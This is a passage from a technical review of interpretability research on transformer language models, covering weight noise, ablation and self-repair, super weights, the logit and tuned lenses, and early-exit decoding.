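The mildest damage, to 10% of the units in a layer, lowered the share of correctly named pictures by 5 to 10 percentage points. The most severe damage left 10–25% of pictures correctly named, and most of the errors were then missing answers or invented words. Noise in the earliest layers did the most harm. Averaged over all settings, about 25% of answers were correct with noise in the first few layers, compared with about 80% with noise in the last. This differs from deletion, where the last layer is often among the most sensitive. One possible reason is that a noisy early layer passes on an abnormal update that all later layers have to process.

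As the noise increased, the model's output probabilities flattened smoothly. This is compatible with the sharp boundaries around activation plateaus, because Yang and colleagues averaged over many pictures and random draws, which would blur sharp jumps that occur at different noise levels. Their weakest noise was also already strong enough to cause errors, so they couldn't have seen a plateau at lower levels.

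Weight noise also matters in practice, because analog chips that compute inside their memory store weights imprecisely. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) compares ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes. It adds noise to all the linear layers at once but leaves the embeddings and the output matrix exact. The diffusion models were more robust. The study measures the accuracy lost to noise separately from any lead a model had beforehand. Otherwise, a model that starts ten points ahead and loses eight would look more robust than a rival that loses only two.

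## Knocking out single components, and how later layers compensate

A layer usually contains dozens of attention heads and thousands of MLP neurons. When researchers remove a single head, the prediction often worsens by much less than the head had been contributing, because later parts of the model change their output to compensate.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the logit of token $t$ is a sum with one term per component, as long as one holds fixed the scale $S$ by which the final normalization divides the stream:

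$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_c \frac{w_t \cdot c}{S}$$

Here $c$ is the vector that a component writes, and $w_t$ is the output matrix's vector for the token, including the normalization's learned weights. Each term is that component's direct effect on the token. (Researchers first subtract the average logit from every logit, because adding the same number to all of them changes no probability.)

The total effect of removing a component is the change in the logit when all later parts run as usual on the altered stream. It combines the lost direct effect with whatever the later parts do differently. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

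$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the removed component's own direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.8. Self-repair is then $-0.8 - (-2.0) = 1.2$, so later components compensated for 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by 2.5, self-repair would be $-0.5$, meaning that the removal had also disrupted later components.

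The 1.2 could come from a later head that starts adding 1.2 after the removal. It could also come from a later neuron that had been subtracting 1.2 in response to the removed head and now stops. In the second case, nothing takes over the removed head's job, but the measured self-repair is the same.

### The Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues first described this kind of backup in 2022, in GPT-2 small. They had traced how the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they removed the name movers, other heads did more of the copying. They suspected that training with dropout had caused this redundancy.

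McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained without any dropout. The evidence therefore isn't limited to open-weight models. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced one layer's attention output with that layer's attention output on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 different replacements. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

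For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the top token's logit more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and his colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

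The late MLPs also compensated. In the intact model, many of them lowered the top token's logit, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that raised that logit was removed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the stack, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The source of the compensation depended on the depth of the removed layer. When an early layer was removed, later attention layers did most of the compensating. When attention layer 23 was removed, nearly all of the compensation came from later MLPs suppressing the predicted token less, rather than from later attention layers. The size of the loss predicted the size of the response best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

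Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, although it might still strengthen the effect. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling because a model in normal use never loses a layer, so the spare capacity looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training steps occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can compensate, but they didn't test this.

### Single heads on ordinary text

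Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads instead of whole attention layers, and used ordinary text from the Pile instead of factual prompts. They tested models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they concentrated on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. On average, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair.

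The repair was partial and varied greatly from token to token. For one head in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of removing the head there. On some tokens, removing the head even raised the correct answer's logit. The paper concludes that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

One cause turned up where they didn't expect any repair. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so nothing comes after the heads in its last layer except the final normalization. Those heads showed self-repair too. The normalization produces it as follows:

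1. The output step divides the stream by $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length.
2. A head with a large direct effect usually pushes the stream in a direction that other components also push it. Removing the head shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to $S'$.
3. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges every remaining contribution by the factor $S/S'$.

If no other component changes its output, the logit therefore changes by

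$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.05. Removing the head that adds 2.0 then changes the logit by $0.05 \times 15 - 1.05 \times 2.0 = -1.35$ instead of $-2.0$, even though the outputs of all other heads and neurons stay the same.

This rescaling can restore some of the model's confidence but not its choice of token. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor (leaving aside a constant that some models add), so it can't change their order. If another token overtakes the correct one when the head is removed, it stays ahead after rescaling. This limit doesn't show up when only one token's logit is measured.

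On average, rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because they had to count negative shares as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%. They also sometimes describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example, rescaling restores 0.65, which is about a third of the head's direct effect but more than half of the 1.2 that the later parts restored.

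A small number of neurons in the last MLP accounted for much of the remaining compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, yet when one of its heads was removed, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons had been suppressing the correct token, like the suppression neurons that Lad and colleagues counted, and suppressed it less once the head was gone. The neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

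### Spare parts or standing opposition

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair among attention scores in the newer Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. These scores set how strongly one position attends to another. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), fine-tuning on the name task steadily increased the self-repair of one name mover, until its behaviour changed abruptly.

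Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the name movers of GPT-2 small. The intact model prefers the correct name to the other name by 2.57 logits on average, and removing the three main name movers changed this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

Their method for finding backup heads measures the effect of removing each remaining head, once from the intact model and once after the name movers have been removed. It identifies backups by an increase in that effect. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based on the intact model alone.

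The backups seem to respond to the loss of these particular heads. Gong and his co-authors also removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth. The method then favoured the backups only 40% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In another test, they removed the name movers but prevented any change in the outputs of the heads their method had picked out. The margin fell sharply, so changes in those heads account for much of the repair. Rescaling can't explain this, because rescaling doesn't require any head to change.

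Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads don't switch on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the answer. They set each neuron to a series of values between its activations on a statement and on a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than deleting it. They label the usual activation $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint $\lambda = 0$ and the opposite activation $\lambda = -1$.

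If later components react to a failure, their contribution to the verdict should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found something closer to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. They call components with a negative slope counterweights. A counterweight's contribution grows in proportion to how much the signal fades. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads they could test showed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

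These results are evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't rule out backup components. A component with $\mathrm{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. It would count as a counterweight in this analysis and as a dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' analysis, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The straight-line result also comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and from components selected because their weights promote or suppress words about truth.

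Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes in the three neurons for which Ahmad and colleagues report the calculation. They point out that this doesn't overturn the earlier 30% figure. They replaced one signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream, whereas deleting a component usually does.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a possible explanation for overlapping heads. Perhaps several heads can do the same job, and the first to detect that it hasn't been done does it and leaves a signal that it is complete. In support of this, the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text when no heads have been removed. In the name task, they start copying names if they receive the stream that the main name movers read. But some basic heads didn't seem to have backups, such as induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.

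Some whole circuits may also lack backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to represent whether something is alive, then repeated its search on what was left. It found no compact backup in any of the models, although the search could have missed one spread thinly over many components.

### What it means to remove a component

Ablation can put a model into internal states that no text would produce, and some self-repair may be a by-product of this. If so, the amount of self-repair should depend on what replaces the component's output. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and checked how often the final normalization enlarged the remaining logits. It did so on every token when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% of tokens when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output on other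 text. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to that logit.

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use helps show how zeroing can go wrong. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 on the true statement moves it one and a half times as far as setting it to the "false" value would. On the false statement, setting it to 0 moves it further from the "true" value, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Setting it to the average, 2, on both statements would erase the difference between them, but a single average for the whole dataset won't be the midpoint of every pair.

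The choice of replacement can also change which components look important. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared zeroing a component's output with replacing it with the component's output on another prompt. GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the first layer's MLP output with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first place to 95th. Over a set of factual prompts, the swap had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing, measured by the squared change in the model's preference for the right answer. This MLP ranked between 9th and 13th of the model's 24 attention and MLP steps under three standard methods, but first when ranked by the gap between the two interventions.

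A swap inserts misleading information as well as removing the right information, so the larger number doesn't mean that the model needs this MLP more than the zeroing test suggests. Guo and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the MLP carries specific content that later layers use, in this case mostly about the kind of fact the prompt asks for.

Because of self-repair, interpretability researchers trying to work out what a network's parts do can't infer from a small ablation effect that a component was idle. The head in the worked example supplied 2.0 of the logit in the intact model, regardless of what happened after its removal. Dormant backups are even harder to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in every measurement that tests components one at a time in the intact model.

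Rushing and Nanda think this compensation is manageable for researchers who only want to find which components matter for a task. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom hides them. Removing a component is a less reliable test where the repair is nearly complete, as it is for the three main name movers. Measuring a component's direct effect isn't a safe substitute, because later MLPs may cancel what it writes, and a component with no direct effect can still matter greatly by feeding later ones. Removing components in groups as well as singly shows more accurately which ones matter.

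The same caution applies to deleting whole layers, because a model may have relied on a layer even if its prediction stays the same when that layer is deleted. Tao and colleagues tested for such compensation and found little sign of it, but changes in a few heads could be hard to detect when measuring a whole layer.

### Parts with no backup

Some tiny parts of a model have no effective backup. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of numbers in the residual stream are enormous. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical entry is about 0.2 in size, while the largest exceeds 2,000. At most four of these massive activations appear in a text. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions of the stream. They arise abruptly in an early layer and stay almost constant until the last few layers.

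Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced such activations to individual weights. In the original Llama-7B, one weight in the output matrix of an early MLP multiplies an unusually large input, producing a massive activation. They call this a super weight. The table shows perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on several multiple-choice and word-prediction tests after the two teams changed these parts.

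| Model and change | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-7B, intact | 5.67 | 70.11% |
| One super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.14% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.22% |

Zeroing at most four activations therefore destroys LLaMA2-7B's performance, while replacing them with their averages has no measurable effect. This shows clearly how much the method of ablation matters. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as constants that the model needs whatever the input. In later layers, most heads direct much of their attention to the tokens with massive activations. When the researchers trained models with explicit constants built into attention, massive activations didn't develop.

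*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the constant forms in Qwen3-4B. In layer 7, the normalization before the MLP enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies it by a factor of hundreds. The resulting vector points in nearly the same direction for every text, and later layers pass it on almost unchanged. However, the model doesn't need the vector to have exactly its usual influence on attention. After fine-tuning, masking some of the dimensions that amplify the vector raised benchmark scores slightly, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU.

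A super weight may do more than produce a massive activation. Without the weight, Llama-7B gave more probability to common function words and punctuation. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues report that restoring the massive activation, but not the weight, recovered 42% of the lost accuracy. Two of the seven restored test scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31%.

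Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. Zeroing just two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, yet accuracy on a set of school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. As with some pruned models, multiple-choice scores reflected little of the damage.

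Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in five other models and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that not every model has super weights. But the published super weights aren't always the largest weights, and Yu and colleagues found them by looking for spikes in the activations. The five newer models could have super weights that a search by size missed.

Better evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched four of these models for activation spikes. Zeroing the suspected critical weights made Qwen3-MoE produce gibberish, but the other three models still wrote coherent text. The three critical weights in Qwen3-MoE were in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*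 had already identified as indispensable. Wesel suggests that most mixture-of-experts models spread their work too evenly for one weight to become critical, though testing this would require expensive training runs.

Later layers have trouble compensating for the loss of a massive activation because one early layer creates it and nearly all later layers use it. Removing it disrupts attention in all of those layers. The damage is also a poor measure of how much the removed part computed. Replacing a massive activation with its average removes any information it could carry about a particular text, yet LLaMA2-7B predicts as well as before.

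## Reading predictions out of intermediate layers

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, without disturbing the computation as an ablation does. If the top-ranked token at that layer is the one the model eventually outputs, the remaining layers may contribute little to that choice.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens and tried it on the 48-layer version of GPT-2. With $W_U$ for the output matrix and the final normalization written as Norm,

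$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

The final state is $h_l$ plus all the later updates, so this gives the same prediction as deleting every layer from $l$ onwards.

In GPT-2, the predictions read from intermediate layers often made sense long before the final layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right kind, and layers after those gave better guesses. Given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", some intermediate layers completed the last word as "autoreceptor" before later layers gave "autoregressive".

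As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate the residual stream in every layer and still do the same computation, and the logit lens would then produce gibberish. Ordinary training discourages such rotations. Each layer only adds to the stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and weight decay favours many small changes over one large one.

The logit lens fails on some other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers its top token was often the one the model had just read, not a plausible next one. They also measured the lens's bias by averaging each token's probability over many positions, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.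 At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token one sixteenth of the overall probability that the model gives it. With a bias that large, some tokens would seem to become more likely from layer to layer in every text.

Belrose and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. Dropping the later updates also drops their average, which the output step may rely on. The way the stream encodes information also drifts with depth, and a few of its dimensions become very large in some layers but not in others. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

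$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_l$ converts layer $l$'s encoding into the one the output step uses. Belrose and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained one such pair per layer to make the lens's prediction match the final layer's as closely as possible. The new lens had much less bias and much lower perplexity.

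The logit lens gives the output that the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The tuned lens gives the best forecast of the final output that a linear map can make from the residual stream at that layer, and this forecast can be correct before the model has computed that output.

### Frequent words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They fed the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and sorted each layer's top token by how common it is. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with 33% at the output. About 80% of those common first-layer tokens differed from the final prediction, as did nearly all of the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

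It is hard to tell whether these guesses come from the early layers or only from the lens. A tuned lens that could extract no information from the residual stream would do best by giving every token its average probability, so its top prediction would always be a very common token. With the logit lens, the top predictions at early layers are mostly rare tokens instead.

Gupta and colleagues checked for probe bias in two ways. The average probability that the tuned lens gave each token matched the final layer's, so the lens doesn't favour common tokens overall. They also retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after cutting the weight of "the" by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top choice in the early layers. These checks make a training fault unlikely, but a well-trained lens with little information to work from would also often rank common tokens first. A more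 cautious conclusion is that the early stream contains little about the next token in a form a linear map can use.

Function words become readable at earlier layers than content words. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, the eventual output first ranked top at around layer 5 on average when it was a determiner such as "the", and closer to layer 20 when it was a noun, verb or adjective. At layer 10, the lens's top token matched the final one almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words.

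The preference for common tokens accounts for part of this gap. If the lens puts "the" first at most positions, it will be right early whenever the model ends up choosing "the". The order was similar when Gupta and colleagues recorded the last time a token crossed each rank threshold. That measure excludes correct guesses that don't last, but not a default that happens to be right and never changes. Most early choices of common tokens are later overturned, so an early "the" is weak evidence that the prediction has settled.

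Factual answers needed more layers. On questions from the MQuAKE dataset, one-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer did so around layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the averages were layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. In "New York City", for example, "City" is easy to predict once the text contains "New York".

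These averages compare different sets of questions, because Gupta and colleagues kept only the tokens that the model got right. For two-token answers in Pythia, they had 353 prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second. When they examined wrong answers, the first token of a long answer no longer needed more depth than a one-token answer, but later tokens still tended to become readable at earlier layers than the first. The pattern in later tokens is therefore more dependable.

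On multiple-choice tasks, the valid options rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and their order kept changing after that. When Pythia judged whether a review was positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases without a lens, by copying the stream from a review question into the same layer of a run on an exam question. The model still answered A, B, C or D if they copied it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they copied it at a late one.

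### When does a prediction count as settled?

Other studies find that predictions settle much later. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to 16 models as they answered 2,000 questions about tables. Most of the models reached stable predictions at 75–90% of their depth, for example at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 57 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Relative to depth, the earliest was Qwen3-4B at layer 24 of 36 (67%) and the latest was Qwen3-30B-A3B at layer 45 of 48 (94%).

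Wang and colleagues count a prediction as stable at the first layer where the overlap between its five likeliest tokens and the final five exceeds 0.3. If overlap means the fraction of tokens shared, this threshold is lenient, at an average of 1.5 tokens in five. The late result may have more to do with the logit lens, which often fails to decode layers that the tuned lens can. Their figures don't conflict with Gupta and colleagues' layer 5 for determiners, because the lens, the criterion and the text all differ.

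Changing only the criterion can reverse a comparison. Wang and colleagues also ran seven of the models on GSM8K maths problems and located the settling point by KL divergence as well. The table gives the settling layer for four of them. TAMA is a Llama model fine-tuned on tables.

| Model | Tables, by KL | Maths, by KL | Tables, by top-5 overlap | Maths, by top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers) | 32 | 27 | 33 | 31 |
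| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 25 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 26 | 29 | 25 | 29 |
| TAMA (32 layers) | 26 | 23 | 25 | 26 |

Five of the seven models needed more layers to settle on tables than on maths when measured by KL divergence, though two of the five needed only one more. Only three models needed more when measured by overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reach the answer at a similar depth in both tasks but adjust the probabilities over more layers on tables. That fits most of their models, but Llama-3.1-8B settled three or four layers earlier on tables than on maths by either measure.

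The two criteria can disagree because KL divergence is also affected by changes in probability that don't alter the ranking. Results also depend on the cutoff. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and never exceeds 1 bit. They call a token settled at the first layer where the divergence from the final prediction is 0.5 or less, even if it rises again later. If the final layer is certain of a token, that token counts as settled once an earlier layer gives it a probability of about 30% if the unit is bits, or about 12% if it is nats. In an example from the open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. When Chen and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.25 in a smaller version of the model, the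 share of late-settling tokens became a weaker guide to whether the answer was right.

Even the text used to train the lens can change the result. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) trained lenses for layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. A lens passed on a token if its top prediction was in the full model's nucleus, the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. A lens trained on explanatory prose passed on 66% of prose tokens but only 17% of code tokens. A lens trained on prose, code and extracted facts passed on 64% of prose tokens and 61% of code tokens. Both lenses read the same layer-12 stream, so the first had missed most of what was readable about code.

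### Stopping early

Early exit puts an intermediate prediction to use. The model stops at layer $l$ if its likeliest token there has a probability above a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\max_v p_l(v) > \lambda$$

Otherwise, the model runs the remaining layers. Kaplan tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a trained lens halfway through its 28 layers. For each kind of text, he chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the tokens predicted early were in the full model's nucleus.

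Each check of the intermediate prediction requires the output step. Kaplan estimates that this step takes as much computation as five layers in this model, whose vocabulary is large for its size. A normal token then takes 33 layers' worth of computation, a token that exits early takes 19, and a token that fails the check takes 38. The last column of the table applies these figures to his exit rates and leaves out smaller overheads.

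| Text | Tokens that exit at half depth | Estimated change in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96% | −40% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 67% | −23% |
| Customer-service replies | 57% | −18% |
| Python functions | 29% | −2% |
| Explanatory prose | 22% | +3% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 8% | +11% |

By this estimate, early exit saves computation only if more than about a quarter of the tokens exit, and for ordinary prose it would take slightly more computation than running the whole model. The output step accounts for a smaller share of the computation in larger models, so fewer of their tokens would need to exit to break even.

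Early exit did the most visible harm in arithmetic, even though arithmetic looks like the best case for it. Kaplan took 60 problems that each of three models solved when run in full. With early exit, in the configuration that agreed best with the full model token by token, the models solved only 10 to 28 of them. A 90% standard allows one in ten early tokens to be a token that the full model would have practically ruled out. A 100-token solution in which 96 tokens exit early could contain nine or ten of these, and one can be enough to make the answer wrong, as with pruned models.

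An early exit also affects the tokens that follow. In every layer, attention reads keys and values computed from earlier positions, and a token that exited early has none for the layers it skipped. Kaplan used the standard method of computing them from the residual stream at the exit layer. Later tokens therefore attend to approximate keys and values in those layers, even when they run through every layer.

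Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers models could skip without a trained lens. They gave the exit rule the similarity between each layer's output and the final layer's, which no real system has. With the loss of accuracy kept within about 5%, Llama2-7B could skip at most 4.7% of its layers on MMLU and 2.1% on GSM8K, Llama3-8B could skip only 0.2% and 0.04%, and Qwen2-7B could skip none.

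Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit because fewer of their layers are redundant. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the newest model in this comparison, is an exception and could skip more than any other (7.3% and 4.5%). They also describe the results as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to one kind of rule. Setting aside the problem of missing keys and values, a model that always picks its top token would write the same text if it stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's. Such a rule would probably skip more, though a real system would have to guess when the match had occurred. The choice of similarity measure also mattered on Qwen3-8B. Comparing logits saved a lot of computation but severely reduced accuracy, while comparing the stream itself or the ten most likely tokens preserved accuracy but saved little.

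### The jump in the last layer

Middle layers usually turn the residual stream only slightly, but the last layer often turns it much further. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) measure each layer's displacement as half its Block Influence, ShortGPT's score for how far a layer turns the stream. The jump rate is 100 times the amount by which the last layer's displacement exceeds the previous layer's. If the second-to-last layer turns the stream by 15 degrees, a jump rate of 10 means the last layer turns it by 40 degrees.

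In eight open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families, the jump rate ranged from 0.5 to 22. The model with the lowest rate had a large jump one layer earlier. The jump also grew during training. In Pythia-1B, it was 1.0 a fifth of the way through training and 11.2 at the end. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 4.9 to 10.3.

Shibata and colleagues suspected that the jump reflects middle layers that do too little. They trained new models of three sizes with a penalty on displacement, weighted most heavily towards the last layers. In the largest, with 3.4 billion parameters, the last layer turned the stream by about 32 degrees without the penalty and about 5 degrees with it. Its average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 60.2% to 60.8% with the penalty, and the smaller models gained 0.4 and 1.0 points. A model can evidently perform well without the jump, but gains this small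 are weak evidence that the jump had limited the models' accuracy.

The stream can change direction sharply without the prediction changing much. Shibata and colleagues also found the jump in a LayerSkip model, whose developers had trained its intermediate layers to predict the next token through the same output step. The last layer may partly convert the stream into a form suited to the output step. That would help explain why predictions tend to settle late under the logit lens, which is applied to earlier layers without this conversion. It would also fit Belrose and colleagues' finding that the pattern of variation in the stream often changes sharply at the last layer.

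### Can an earlier layer do better than the last?

On ordinary text, the last layer gives the best next-token predictions on average. Belrose and colleagues found that perplexity under the tuned lens tended to fall from one layer to the next. Claims that an intermediate layer is better are mostly about something other than next-token prediction.

One such use is estimating confidence. *Beyond the Final Layer*, a 2025 study of multilingual models, reads a confidence score from every layer with the model's own output step. The answers still come from the last layer, but the study reports that scores from middle layers match the accuracy of those answers better than scores from the last layer do.

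A layer's activations can also serve as input to a separate classifier. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers consistently performed better with activations from intermediate layers than with those from the last layer. This is plausible because the last layer's output has to single out the next token and may lose other information about the text.

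Some methods use intermediate layers to change what the model writes. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses early exit on classification tasks to limit the harm from misleading material in the prompt. Chen and colleagues describe DoLa, a 2023 method that contrasts the scores of a late layer with those of an earlier one to make answers more factual. DoLa benefits from the earlier layer's prediction being worse, because it can then favour tokens whose probability rises between the two layers. For example, if one token rises from 5% to 30% while another stays at 35%, the last layer alone would favour the second token, but the contrast can favour the first.

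### What a lens can miss

The later layers may not use a token that a lens can decode from an earlier layer. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it could rely on a feature that only correlates with the right answer. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's prediction and removing them from the model's activations. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This suggests that the lens generally relies on features the model also uses, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the early prediction of any particular token.

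The opposite error occurs when the lens fails to show information the model already has. In one example, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". At the second occurrence, the model predicted "plasma" correctly, but the logit lens showed it only in the last layers. At the first occurrence, the word remained unusually easy to read throughout the layers. The model seems to have kept the word at that earlier position and retrieved it late, so the lens couldn't read it at the final position until then.

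Information can also be at the right position but not yet in a form that the lens decodes into the exact answer tokens. In three of Gupta and colleagues' four models, the layer at which the tuned lens showed all the valid options in the top ranks matched the layer at which copying the stream began to carry over the type of answer. In Llama3-8B, the valid options reached the top ranks several layers after copying began to have this effect. Around the layer where the effect began, the lens's top choices for review questions included "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, and for exam questions they sometimes included an option in lower case.

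## Tracing which layers build on which, and whether harder problems go deeper

A lens can show that an answer is readable at some layer, but not whether later layers use it. Csordás and colleagues tested this by removing one layer's update and measuring how much later layers' updates changed. They worked mainly on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems from GSM8K for most measurements. They repeated much of the work on the 8B and 405B versions and on three Qwen 3 models.

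### The size and direction of each update

They first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the stream it is added to, $\lVert u_l\rVert / \lVert h_l\rVert$. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. Because the stream grows, the ratio should fall in later layers, but steady growth would make it fall gradually.

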